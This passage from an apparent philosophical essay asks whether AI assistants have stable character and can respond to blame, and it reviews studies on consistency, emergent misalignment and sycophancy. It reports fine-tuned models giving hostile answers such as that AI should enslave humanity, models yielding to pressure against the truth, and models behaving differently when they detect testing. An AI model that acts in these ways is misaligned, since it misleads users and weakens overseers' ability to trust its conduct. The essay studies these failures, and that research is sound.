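Only the second request separates the two explanations. As a control, the researchers should suppress an equally prominent but irrelevant concept, because damaging a network almost anywhere might change its answers. The hardest part may be finding a representation of danger to householders in particular, which no single word expresses. Outsiders can try the experiment on open-weight models, but they depend on the developers for the leading closed models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that no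 leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of results even on faithfulness.

It is still unclear whether the findings generalize, mainly because few studies have made models find the moral considerations for themselves. A study could test this by hiding the incident report among the emails, or by inventing a trade with unfamiliar hazards so that the model couldn't recall a warning it had read.

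Models clearly revise their positions under pressure, but we don't know how often they also revise them because an objection is good. An experimenter could give the assistant a good objection and a bad one of the same length, in the same tone, from the same user. If it changed its rule only for the good one, she could then ask for the lifeguard's reference to see whether it applied the new rule there. She would have to repeat both steps for honesty and for privacy, because passing the test for danger wouldn't show that the assistant can weigh anything else.

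## Whether a model has a stable character and can respond to blame

If the experiments on the electrician's letter showed that the assistant refused because householders could get hurt, we would know its reason on one occasion. But people who call a clerk honest usually expect her to tell the truth next week too, to other clients and when it is awkward. They would stop calling her honest if her truthfulness turned out to depend on how somebody had phrased a request.

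### Consistency across prompts, roles and languages

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to rate their views on 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7. As a check, they reworded a sample of the dilemmas twice. The models' most likely answer was the same for all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the sample. But the order of the dilemmas on the scale barely changed, so most of the changes in answers were probably small, such as from 5 to 6. A person whose opinions varied that much wouldn't seem to lack a stable character.

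Bigger reversals also happen. In an example from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, is asked whether to dismiss a remorseful employee. After one prompt it writes that leniency shows mercy, and after another that dismissing him shows steadfastness and integrity. A good debater can also argue both sides on request, so the contradiction counts against the model's character only if the model gives both answers as its own view. A model's text often doesn't show whether it is giving its view or arguing the side the prompt called for.

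Models' values also seem to vary with language. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, cites studies that found erratic variation, and a suggestion that we think of a model as a superposition of cultural perspectives, any of which a prompt can bring out, rather than as an individual with its own values. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares eight models' answers to 600 questions about personal relationships in 12 languages. Advice that a model gave under a persona differed in style from advice it generated in the native language, and the size and direction of the difference varied between groups of languages. But differences in style needn't reflect differences in values, since a doctor may be blunter in German than in Japanese without caring less about her patients.

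Consistency is different from accuracy. A model could score 60% in two languages by failing different questions in each, as *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out. Consistency also isn't always a merit. A model that gave a user from Mexico the typical American answer in every language would be consistent, but its answers wouldn't take into account where the user is from.

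Stable character depends on whether a consideration keeps its weight when nothing relevant has changed. An honest woman can tell a frightened child less than she tells a tax inspector without being inconsistent. But if the assistant declined to write the owner's letter in English and wrote it in Polish, tact wouldn't explain the difference, because the language doesn't affect how dangerous the faulty socket is. A model can also behave differently when it detects signs of testing, so a consistent record in tests may overstate how consistent it is elsewhere.

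### Human conduct depends on the situation too

Few people would have a character if having one required behaving well in all circumstances. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson had theology students walk past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, but only 10% of those in a hurry did. Two years later Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon reported that 80% of passers-by helped a man with his arm in a cast who had dropped some books, but only 15% did when a loud lawnmower was running nearby. Situationist philosophers such as John Doris conclude that broad traits like kindness explain much less of what people do than we suppose.

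Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, summarise the replies to situationism. Some critics doubt the experiments. Others revise their idea of a trait to allow for the influence of situations. Still others argue that virtue is a skill few people master, so the experiments show only that it is rare.

Shaw and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models. They put a short, irrelevant passage about, for example, a picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell before a moral choice. Some of the choices were easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore him. In these cases, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the right action by more than 30% on average compared with no passage. Compared with a neutral passage, the largest average drop in any model was a little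 over 10%, so the mere presence of extra text probably caused much of the effect.

GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, didn't significantly change its judgements of other people's conduct. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect in easy cases, but telling it to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

Shaw and colleagues think their results favour holding the people who design models and decide where to use them morally responsible, rather than the models. Keeping a model out of situations that bring out its worst conduct is sensible. But situationism hasn't led most of us to stop appraising one another, so the same kind of evidence can't disqualify only models. Such evidence does give us a reason to appraise narrower traits. A man can be scrupulous about money and still lie about his age, and an assistant might similarly be truthful in references but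 not honest in everything.

Even perfectly consistent conduct would not settle what character a model has, or whether it has one. Aristotle distinguished a virtuous person from a merely continent one, who does the right thing while wanting to do something else. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses his ethics to argue that a language model might have states that work like emotions without having a character. According to the same paper, earlier writers on virtue and AI mostly haven't explained how to probe the dispositions behind a system's conduct. Retraining experiments are one way to find out what else a model is disposed to do.

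### When a narrow lesson changes everything

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small, specialised set of examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it occurred in 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of its answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

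The team also fine-tuned a model on the same faulty code presented as material for a security course, and the broad change largely disappeared, so the code alone hadn't caused it. One explanation is that code with hidden faults is evidence about what sort of author would write it, and training shifts the model toward writing as that sort of author everywhere. A rival explanation is that training alters whichever parts of the network help with the narrow task, and some of those parts happen to affect other conduct.

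*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests these explanations on one open model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, the model's internal states already contained a set of directions that seemed to encode personas. When the experimenters removed these directions from the internal states throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the directions to a model that had never had the bad training, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. Removing the directions only from the updates to the network's parameters made almost no difference. These results fit the explanation in terms of authors better, at least for this model.

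*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods. Researchers still dispute its cause. Any single rate needs caution, because it can change considerably when a different judge scores the same answers, and it doesn't separate bad values from a general loss of ability. The effect is also uneven across questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

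Some of the change seems reversible. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The researchers had extracted a direction for honesty from the model before this training. Pushing the retrained model's internal states along that direction halved the rate with one method and cut it to 24.2% with another.

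An ethical outlook learned from narrow training can also carry over to other topics. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models that were each fine-tuned only on material about harassment, written from the standpoint of a different moral theory. When asked whether people should try to perfect their characters, three agreed, but the consequentialist model added that rightness depends on consequences, and the model trained on duties appealed to the inviolable standing of persons. This may show only that the vocabulary a model learns carries over to new topics.

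A model can have a real character even if training on a few thousand lines of bad code can overturn it, as happens in emergent misalignment. If a drug could make an honest woman a liar overnight, she would still have been honest the day before. A character that retraining could destroy might also be perfectly steady as long as nobody retrained the model. That the change extends beyond code even counts somewhat in favour of character, because if a model had only a collection of separate habits, training on bad code should have changed only how it wrote code.

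### Weights, running copies and personas

Suppose the assistant refuses on Monday to write a dishonest reference for the electrician. On Tuesday, another firm's software prompts the same network to play Max, a cheerful office worker who never lets a customer down, and Max writes an equally dishonest reference for a careless gas fitter. Whether Monday's refusal still deserves praise depends on whether we were praising the network or the character it was playing.

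If we were praising the trained weights, the parameters that every copy of the model shares, Tuesday's conduct would undermine that praise. The same weights produced both letters, so we can say only that they produce honesty under some instructions and dishonesty under others. That is useful to a buyer, but it hardly describes anyone's character, and people don't call a woman's brain honest even though her honesty depends on it.

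If we are praising the running copy, which exists for one conversation, what happened on Tuesday is irrelevant, because Monday's copy did nothing wrong. In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, timfduffy leans toward this view because models have a loose identity that can differ between copies, and little or no memory from one conversation to the next. He compares blaming one copy for another's conduct to blaming him for what he did in a branch of the universe that split from ours long ago. He would accept responsibility for what he did in a very similar branch, so on his view two copies with the same instructions might share some of the blame.

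But a copy that lasts ten minutes has little time to show a settled trait. We could still praise its one act, but we would have to look beyond that copy for a lasting character.

The most natural place to look is the persona, the pattern of values and manner that training produces, that appears in most conversations, and that users know by name. If we were praising the persona, it still deserves the credit for Monday, and Tuesday's letter was Max's work. Unlike a character in a novel, a persona can send a letter that a real employer relies on, which helps answer the objection that it is no more an agent than a fictional character is. The experiments on persona directions also suggest that a persona corresponds to something in the network that influences the model's behaviour.

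A better objection is that saying the assistant was being Max excuses it too easily. An actor can play a forger on stage without doing anything wrong, but not forge real cheques in costume. If the assistant's honesty is more than part of a role, it should stay honest while playing Max whenever a real person will rely on the result. A user can test this by asking Max for a dishonest letter in a short story and then for one to send.

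Developers now describe the persona they are aiming for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes the authors describing the document as their best understanding of "what makes for good character", and reports that they don't claim to fully understand what Claude is.

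Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes an ideal character for Claude, which outsiders can compare with Claude's conduct. The description doesn't show what Claude is actually like, and the document says that the model's outputs might not always live up to it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that Claude's constitution ranks those who may direct the model, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on it, and then users. An assistant trained this way might refuse to write a dishonest letter because it cares about strangers or because someone higher in the ranking has forbidden such letters. A stranger who gets hurt has given the assistant no instructions and may have no place in the ranking, but she may still have a complaint against it.

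### Accepting a complaint or giving in to one

Suppose the owner relents and the assistant writes a frank letter that reports the shock. The letter also mentions that the electrician was off work with depression, which he had told the owner in confidence and which doesn't affect his work. The electrician sees the letter and writes to the assistant, "You had no right to put that in. Take it out."

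His complaint is right if he means the depression but wrong if he means the untested flat, because the new employer is entitled to know about the flat. An agent with second-personal competence complies with a demand because it is legitimate, so it would delete the mention of the depression and keep the mention of the flat, even though the complaint is worded the same way in both cases.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes or wants at the expense of truth or good judgement. A sycophantic assistant would delete whatever the user complained about, while a stubborn one would delete nothing. To tell them apart, we have to vary both whether the user is right and how hard they press.

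| | He asks once, politely | He asks five times, swears and threatens to report the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The letter mentions his depression | Deletes it and admits that including it was wrong | Does the same, for the same reason |
| The letter mentions the untested flat | Keeps it and explains why the employer should know | Keeps it, perhaps with more sympathy |

We would expect these responses from a competent assistant. An experimenter could run each case 100 times on two assistants and count how often each assistant deletes the disputed passage. The numbers below are invented.

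| | Depression, asks once | Depression, presses hard | Flat, asks once | Flat, presses hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 | 92 | 6 | 10 |
| Assistant B | 40 | 95 | 8 | 80 |

On average across the two levels of pressure, A deletes the passage 83 percentage points more often when the complaint is valid. On average across the two complaints, pressure raises A's deletion rate by 3 points. For B, validity raises the rate by 23.5 points and pressure raises it by 63.5. But a test that used only angry people with valid complaints would give B the higher score, and one that used only polite people with invalid complaints would show almost no difference between them.

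Pressure needn't have exactly zero effect, because someone who keeps protesting may be telling us how much the matter hurts him. The two complaints also have to be clear cases, since competent people disagree about borderline ones.

Passing wouldn't quite establish competence, because Darwall's naive practical reasoner, who cares only about producing good results, could also delete the mention of depression to prevent harm. To detect this, the experimenter could vary who gives permission. If the electrician says he wants the new employer to know about his depression, the assistant may leave it in, even if it expects the disclosure to hurt his chances slightly. The owner's permission changes nothing, because the confidence isn't hers to waive. An assistant that got both cases right would have shown some grasp of whose claim to confidentiality it was.

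### What studies of sycophancy have found

Many sycophancy tests mix the validity of an objection with the pressure behind it. In SycEval, as *FIGS* (2026) describes it, a challenger rebuts a model's answer at four levels: it contradicts the answer, then adds a claim of expertise, then a justification, and finally a made-up citation. Each step adds apparent evidence as well as pressure. SycEval also counts every change of answer as sycophancy, even from wrong to right, though it reports the two directions separately.

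*SWAY* (2026) isolates the effect of pressure by changing only how certain the user sounds. Six models shifted their answers, including answers to moral questions. But the paper acknowledges that a model that ignored everything users told it would do very well on this measure.

Scorers also have to decide how to treat a model that changes to the correct answer by luck. The rubric in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, doesn't count a change toward the correct answer as sycophantic, whatever prompted it. This makes sense for measuring how often users mislead a model, but not for testing whether the model can recognise a good complaint. An assistant that deleted the depression only because the electrician swore would have done the right thing for a bad reason.

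Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, come closer to the two-by-two test. They told nine models, at three levels of strength, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On factual questions with strong pressure, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers and abandoned 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. The ratio of each model's correction rate to its abandonment rate averages 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones.

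Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's moral views bore no relation to the benchmark's, both kinds of pressure would push it to give up its own view, and it should resist both equally even if it judged complaints very well. The pressure also came without reasons, so there was no valid complaint to recognise. And the models, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current.

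Kim and Flanigan also found that asking the models to reason briefly raised both moral figures to about 51%, while telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions lowered both to about 17%. When they examined 250 moral cases in which a model reasoned and then gave in, they found that the pressure had usually distorted the reasoning itself. So an assistant might write a thoughtful paragraph accepting a complaint because it had already begun to give in.

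Studies that do give models evidence about factual questions show mixed results. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four small open models gave up right answers when a user merely insisted, and how often they corrected wrong ones when they received a relevant note. Qwen3-8B gave up 17% of its right answers and corrected 54% of its wrong ones, while Llama-3.1-8B gave up 71% and corrected 61%. On average, all four models corrected fewer mistakes when the same note appeared as the user's own claim. That would be a serious fault in an agent that had to answer to people, because the person it harmed would usually be the one telling it what happened.

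Training a model to resist insistence can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, its rate of giving in on one set of questions fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting mistakes fell by about 50. Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) report that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98%. Half of the suggestions in these tests were correct, so Opus 5's low rates seem to come more from seldom changing its answer than from judging suggestions well.

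Shapira and colleagues also told models that only a private grader would see their answers, but the user's false belief swayed them about as much as before. This suggests that the models err less from trying to please the user than from giving a bare assertion too much weight. If so, they are closer to gullible people than to flatterers, and we tend to judge gullible people less harshly.

A model's ability to recognise good complaints may also depend on how much room it has to think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had small models answer multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens for its response, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and gave up 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens the figures were 43% and 14%. If $a$ is the share of answers that were right at first, $c$ the rate of correction and $k$ the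 rate of giving up right answers, the challenge changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)c - ak.$$

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, so with the longer replies it gained about 5.7 points.

Lee also found that an internal signal associated with correcting wrong answers helped predict when a model would abandon right ones if its replies were short, but not when they were longer. Ma and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, found that yielding to users and accepting good evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network. Lee's result is encouraging because a competent model must accept good evidence without yielding to users. But the result comes from factual questions, and when Kim and Flanigan asked older models to reason briefly about moral questions, the models became easier to push in both directions.

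### An apology that nobody remembers

"You're right, I'm sorry" is poor evidence that a model has accepted a complaint, so we have to look at what the model does next. In Lee's experiment, the open model OLMo-2 7B began about 80% of its replies with a concession like this but gave up only about 20% of its right answers.

Suppose the assistant does well by this standard. It deletes the sentence about the electrician's depression and asks the employer to disregard the earlier version. The next day, another copy of the assistant, with no record of the conversation, includes a plumber's medical history in a reference. The electrician might reasonably wonder whether the apology meant much.

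A commenter on the forum essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that language models can't be responsible for anything, partly because they can't make amends and don't continue to exist as a coherent thing. The claim about amends is too strong, since an assistant with access to a firm's mail can correct a letter it got wrong. It has no money to compensate anyone, but a clerk with no money can still be responsible for a mistake.

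The lack of continuity is more serious. A man with a brain injury that prevents him from forming new memories might break his neighbour's vase, apologise, sweep up the pieces, and forget it all within an hour. His apology would still seem to count for something, because he understood that he had wronged her and did what he could about it. But an apology normally also includes a promise to be more careful, and he can't make that promise unless he has a way of reminding himself.

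How much this matters for the assistant depends on what we hold to account. A single running copy can answer fully for its own letter, since it will write no others after the conversation ends. If we hold the persona to account, the electrician's complaint does not change it, and the next conversation starts with the same persona. To change the persona, somebody would have to add the complaint to its training or to notes that later copies read.

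An assistant's notes about its past can also be false. Wang and Koch told models that they had previously given a certain answer to a dilemma, when the experimenters had chosen it. The models moved further toward a view presented as their own earlier answer than toward the same view from other sources. Someone could therefore plant a promise the assistant never made in its notes, and the assistant might keep it as its own. People can also come to believe they made promises they didn't, but most can check a supposed promise against their other memories, while a new copy of the assistant may have only the note.

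### Whether a chatbot only adapts to what people type

Monti draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to argue that chatbots can't be held to account in conversation. According to Habermas, anyone who speaks sincerely to reach an understanding with others implicitly claims that what she says is true, that she is right to say it, and that she means it. Each claim depends on a relation to something beyond language. We can challenge the truth of what speakers say because they live in the same world, its rightness because they have social ties, and its sincerity because they have an inner life that their conduct can bear out or contradict. Habermas calls these shared surroundings the lifeworld. Monti thinks that a chatbot has no such relations and that its claims therefore only derive from those of the people who wrote its training text.

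He also thinks that a chatbot isn't free to redirect itself in response to reasons. It can correct a mistake or change its tone when a user objects, but it can't question the guidelines its developer has imposed. If the developer bans a word, for example, the chatbot can't use it, and it can't contest or revise the ban. On this view, even an assistant that did perfectly on the two-by-two test would only be adapting to what the electrician had typed.

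The example of the banned word conflates using the word, criticising the ban and repealing it. A filter can stop a model from printing a word without stopping it from arguing that the ban is foolish. A model usually can't repeal its developer's rule, but a clerk can't repeal her firm's rules either. She can still object to a rule and, in a bad enough case, refuse to follow it. We can test whether a model can do this because it sees what is wrong with the rule.

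The fact that a chatbot adapts to input also doesn't settle whether it can respond to blame. A clerk adapts to input too, since a complaint can't change her mind unless it reaches her. We need to know what in the complaint changes her conduct. She has adapted for the right reason if she responds to the fact that the electrician spoke in confidence, and would respond the same way whether he whispered or shouted. timfduffy makes a similar point in favour of models, writing that whether one is convinced depends on the strength of the argument, but the sycophancy studies show that this is only partly true.

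Monti's appeal to the lifeworld is harder to answer. An assistant that reads the firm's mail and sends letters has some relation to the world it writes about, and it can find out that a letter misled somebody. But it has no body that a bad socket could injure, and no reputation in the town. It is unsettled whether it has an inner life that could make its apology sincere, and Monti's denial needs more support than he gives it. Still, his account identifies something missing from most conversations with an assistant. If the electrician persuades a clerk that confidences matter, both can rely on that agreement next month, whereas the assistant probably won't remember being persuaded.

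People who apply Darwall's account directly to AI often reach a similar conclusion. They say that holding someone to account requires each party to recognise the other's authority, and that a language model only simulates this recognition. In their view, resenting a model is therefore confused or at best metaphorical, and the model's fluency may tempt users to treat it as a moral authority. They recommend treating what it writes as provisional material for people to use when they deliberate with one another.

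The recommendation is sound even if models turn out to be competent, since a competent colleague can also be wrong. But the argument assumes what it needs to show. Darwall's definition of competence does not rule out a trained network, and a fluent reply could come from either simulation or the real capacity. We would learn more from the electrician's two complaints, which use the same words but vary in force, than from the fluency of the reply.
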